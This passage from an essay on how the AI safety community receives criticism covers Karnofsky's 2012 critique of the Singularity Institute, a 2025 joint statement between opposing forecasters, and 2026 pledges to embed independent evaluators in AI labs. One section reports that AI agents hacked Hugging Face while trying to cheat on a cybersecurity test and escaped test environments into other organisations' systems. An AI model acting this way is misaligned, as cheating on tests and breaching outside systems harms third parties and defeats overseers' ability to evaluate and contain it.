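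Judges can read fairly and still not change their minds, because even the best of 135 essays may be unconvincing. To let outsiders assess whether the judges read fairly, each judge could publish their estimates from before and after reading each winning essay, with a sentence on why the estimate did or didn't change. This would add very little work.

The choice of judges also matters. Commenting on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), one reader said the contest would be more credible with judges who represented the whole field. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most submissions to come from people with worldviews similar to the staff's, and feared that the judges might miss an excellent point from anyone else because its style was unfamiliar. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges for this reason.

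The prizes cost about $1,700 per submission, plus the judges' time. That is cheap for such a large donor. But a venue that depends on one funder can close when the funder does, as happened with the Future Fund's competition.

### Criticism that nobody minds

Communities can also welcome criticism that doesn't require them to change anything. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, gives examples from his profession in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. Psychiatrists who hear that their field is racist will nod along, because no one in particular is accused of doing anything wrong. They may start a fight if someone asks whether an older class of antidepressants should rank higher in their treatment guidelines, or whether it is ethical to charge poor patients a three-digit fee for missing an appointment.

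Alexander also noticed that he could predict the conclusion of a sweeping criticism before he read it. He couldn't predict the conclusion of a specific criticism about criminal justice, because a programme might have turned out to be either more or less effective than others. If a critic would say the same of any organisation, her criticism of this one is hardly evidence against it. However, everyone at the talk could have predicted that somebody would mention the breaker, and a predictable conclusion like that can still be true, and the reasons for it may be new.

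AI safety shows the same pattern. Insiders told McLean that their community was too insular, but saying so did not commit anyone to act. By contrast, the researchers whose studies Summerfield and colleagues criticised argued back.

One can also argue the opposite, that organisations accept small, specific criticisms to fend off criticism of their basic approach. In the podcast version of his follow-up (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Alexander says he had expected somebody to write an article arguing this, and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz then wrote something like it. Both probably happen. A contest can guard against both by inviting criticism of any size and asking each critic which estimate, decision or published sentence should change if she is right.

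### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

A contest can award prizes without anyone changing anything, so a contest alone doesn't meet Longino's second condition. To meet it, a community could promise to answer serious criticism in public, saying which points it concedes, which it disputes and what it will do differently.

The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, did something close to this in 2012. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in a long LessWrong post why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors (Karnofsky, 2012).

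He had always thought its argument skipped important steps, but for a long time he blamed his own poor understanding. After many conversations with supporters and well-informed non-supporters, he concluded that his objections were more than the "layman's misunderstandings" some supporters had called them.

The institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit what humans want. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked such a design, switching it on would be more than 90 per cent likely to end in disaster, because nobody could have tested the theory first. He also thought the institute had ignored the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and a tool like Google Maps, which works out and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. His other main objection was that the institute's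 work would matter only if AI developed in one rather specific way.

He was equally critical of the institute's confidence in its own rationality. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on the subject, but compared them to essays about the qualities of a good basketball player, which don't show that the writer can play. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would recognise. He also thought that when people rejected the institute's arguments, it tended to blame their inferior rationality instead of re-examining the arguments, which would be a self-sealing defence.

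Karnofsky told the institute how it could change his mind. He would read up to 50,000 words that its director or a majority of its board had officially approved as a response. These terms stopped the required reading from growing indefinitely and made the institute choose which arguments to defend. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that most supporters he met relied mainly on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success made the institute the best charity. For some time he thought this argument was the main disagreement, although leading figures at the institute rejected it too.

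### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the criticism before Karnofsky posted it and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". The second part is an important admission because, if nobody had published a clear answer about tools and agents, the supporters who called Karnofsky's objections a layman's misunderstandings were faulting him for not knowing something he couldn't have looked up.

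Muehlhauser's full answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, responds to the post point by point. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and hadn't tried very hard to get them, and that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. But he rejected Karnofsky's test of rationality, because rationality only weakly predicts success in life. That objection is fair, but it leaves the institute with even less evidence that its staff were unusually rational.

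Yudkowsky answered the point about tools separately in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critical article. In Muehlhauser's summary, he argued that a tool powerful enough to matter has hidden dangers of its own, and that making it safe takes the same expertise. Yudkowsky also said the institute hadn't dealt with the idea before because Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious solution was to merge humans with AI, other prominent people each had a different favourite, and nobody could answer them all in advance. This excuses the institute for not having written an answer, but not the supporters who had talked as if there were one.

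Karnofsky had identified real faults, but it is harder to say what his criticism changed. Muehlhauser said he had been working on the institute's problems before the post appeared, so the post can't be credited with all the repairs. Karnofsky had complained about the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, and Muehlhauser could report better financial controls and court judgments against two former employees. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser also recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he became director. Most of them said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

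Karnofsky was still talking with the staff more than a year after his criticism. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking who was doing what. Yudkowsky said he would next describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, which was at least the kind of writing Karnofsky had found lacking.

Karnofsky, the critic, also changed his mind. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists the risks of advanced AI first. He had originally guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying and weren't bothering to explain them, but he gave up this idea as he got to know the field. So he had assumed that the sceptics had background knowledge he lacked, much as he had earlier assumed it of the institute's supporters.

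Answering criticism this openly took a lot of senior staff time and gave other critics material to use against the institute. One commenter asked whether an organisation that had neglected basic management advice might also be neglecting the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. That is a reasonable inference, since carelessness in one area is some evidence of carelessness in another. But if readers only punish concessions, organisations will make fewer of them. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's admission strongly in the institute's favour.

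### Writing down what both sides accept

Public standards require people who disagree to say what they agree on and how a third party could judge between them. Two groups with very different expectations of AI tried part of this in 2025. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did.

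The two sides began by arguing. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI progress has strict speed limits, and mentions three earlier debates between members of the two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground was hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. This explanation resembles telling critics that they lack the context, but it applies equally to both sides.

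In November the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed about whether AI would radically transform the world within ten years. But Kapoor and the other signatories agreed that its economic effects could rival those of the internet, that alignment remains unsolved, and that developers therefore can't rely on training alone to make AI safe. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require transparency and independent audits, and prevent AI systems from improving themselves unmonitored.

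After this, nobody could plausibly say that Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change only because they haven't come across the arguments. An insider who assumes sceptics think alignment is easy is also wrong about these two. But this took three debates, a long rebuttal and about seven months, and it applies only to the people who signed, so a newcomer who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might still not know the material.

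The agreed points also can't show which side is right. For example, both sides thought AI could still be failing at routine tasks in 2029, so both would be surprised if those failures ended early. A useful standard needs dated questions on which the two sides expect different answers, like the cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. They could start with how much faster AI research goes once AI does most of it.

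### Letting outsiders see confidential evidence

Sometimes the engineer can't do the reading because a lab won't let her see it. The lab can tell any critic that she would be more or less worried if she knew what its staff know. Under Longino's fourth condition, the lab's ownership of the evidence shouldn't decide the argument, so the lab should let an independent person examine the evidence and report on it.

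AI companies came under pressure to do this in 2026. Muehlhauser had correctly argued in 2012 that people would build agents as well as tools because agents are so useful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and how Anthropic's models got from test environments into other organisations' real systems. METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face attack, and METR began investigating Anthropic's incidents.

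In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia then signed a White House document. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the document includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

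Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says evaluators will have about as much access as an employee, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

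OpenAI had made less progress by early October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from interviews if staff fear being dismissed for what they say.

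An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that a lab's safeguards have a serious flaw. An independent evaluator approves sound safeguards 95 per cent of the time and flawed ones 30 per cent of the time, so her approval lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.12. An evaluator who hopes to win other work from the lab approves sound safeguards just as often, but flawed ones 70 per cent of the time, so his approval lowers the chance only to 0.24. His criticism would still raise it to 0.72, if the lab lets him publish it.

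Access doesn't make the tests better. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about anything beyond the test's specific settings. An evaluator can confirm that a lab has the evidence it claims and still find that the evidence doesn't support the lab's conclusion.

### How to word the reply

Most exchanges need no contest or evaluator, and a better sentence may be enough. Muehlhauser promised a reply to every question that followed a template. The questioner had to quote his exact words, say what they seemed to imply and say what they failed to take into account. This saves arguments about what he had claimed. An insider can be just as specific about what a critic is missing:

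- **When an answer exists:** "You're assuming that someone could reach the breaker. These three pages argue that the system would prevent it. If you still disagree after reading them, show me where they go wrong, and I'll answer or drop the point."
- **When the critic has misread a word:** "By 'wants' I only mean that the system steers towards an outcome. Does your objection still work?"
- **When the insider can't explain:** "I think you're wrong but I can't say why yet, so don't change your mind on my account. Here is something I expect to happen by next June that you probably don't."
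- **When the evidence is confidential:** "I can't show you my evidence, but this evaluator has seen it and is free to say whether it supports me."
- **When there is no time:** "I haven't read your argument and I'm not going to. I don't know whether it's right."

The critic can answer in the same way:

- **Before reading:** "Which step of my objection do you think this will defeat?"
- **After reading:** "I take it to say that the system would act before anyone reached the breaker. Is that fair? I still don't see how it would know that we were coming."
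- **After a mistake:** "I misread you and I withdraw that point. My other objection doesn't depend on it."
- **When the insider names no text or step:** "I can't check that, so I'm leaving my objection as it is. I'll look again if you find the passage."

If the engineer says she still doesn't see how the system would know, the researcher may be unable to explain it. He can admit this and keep his conclusion for other reasons, as Pope did when Yudkowsky corrected him about learning, but he should then be a little less sure of it.
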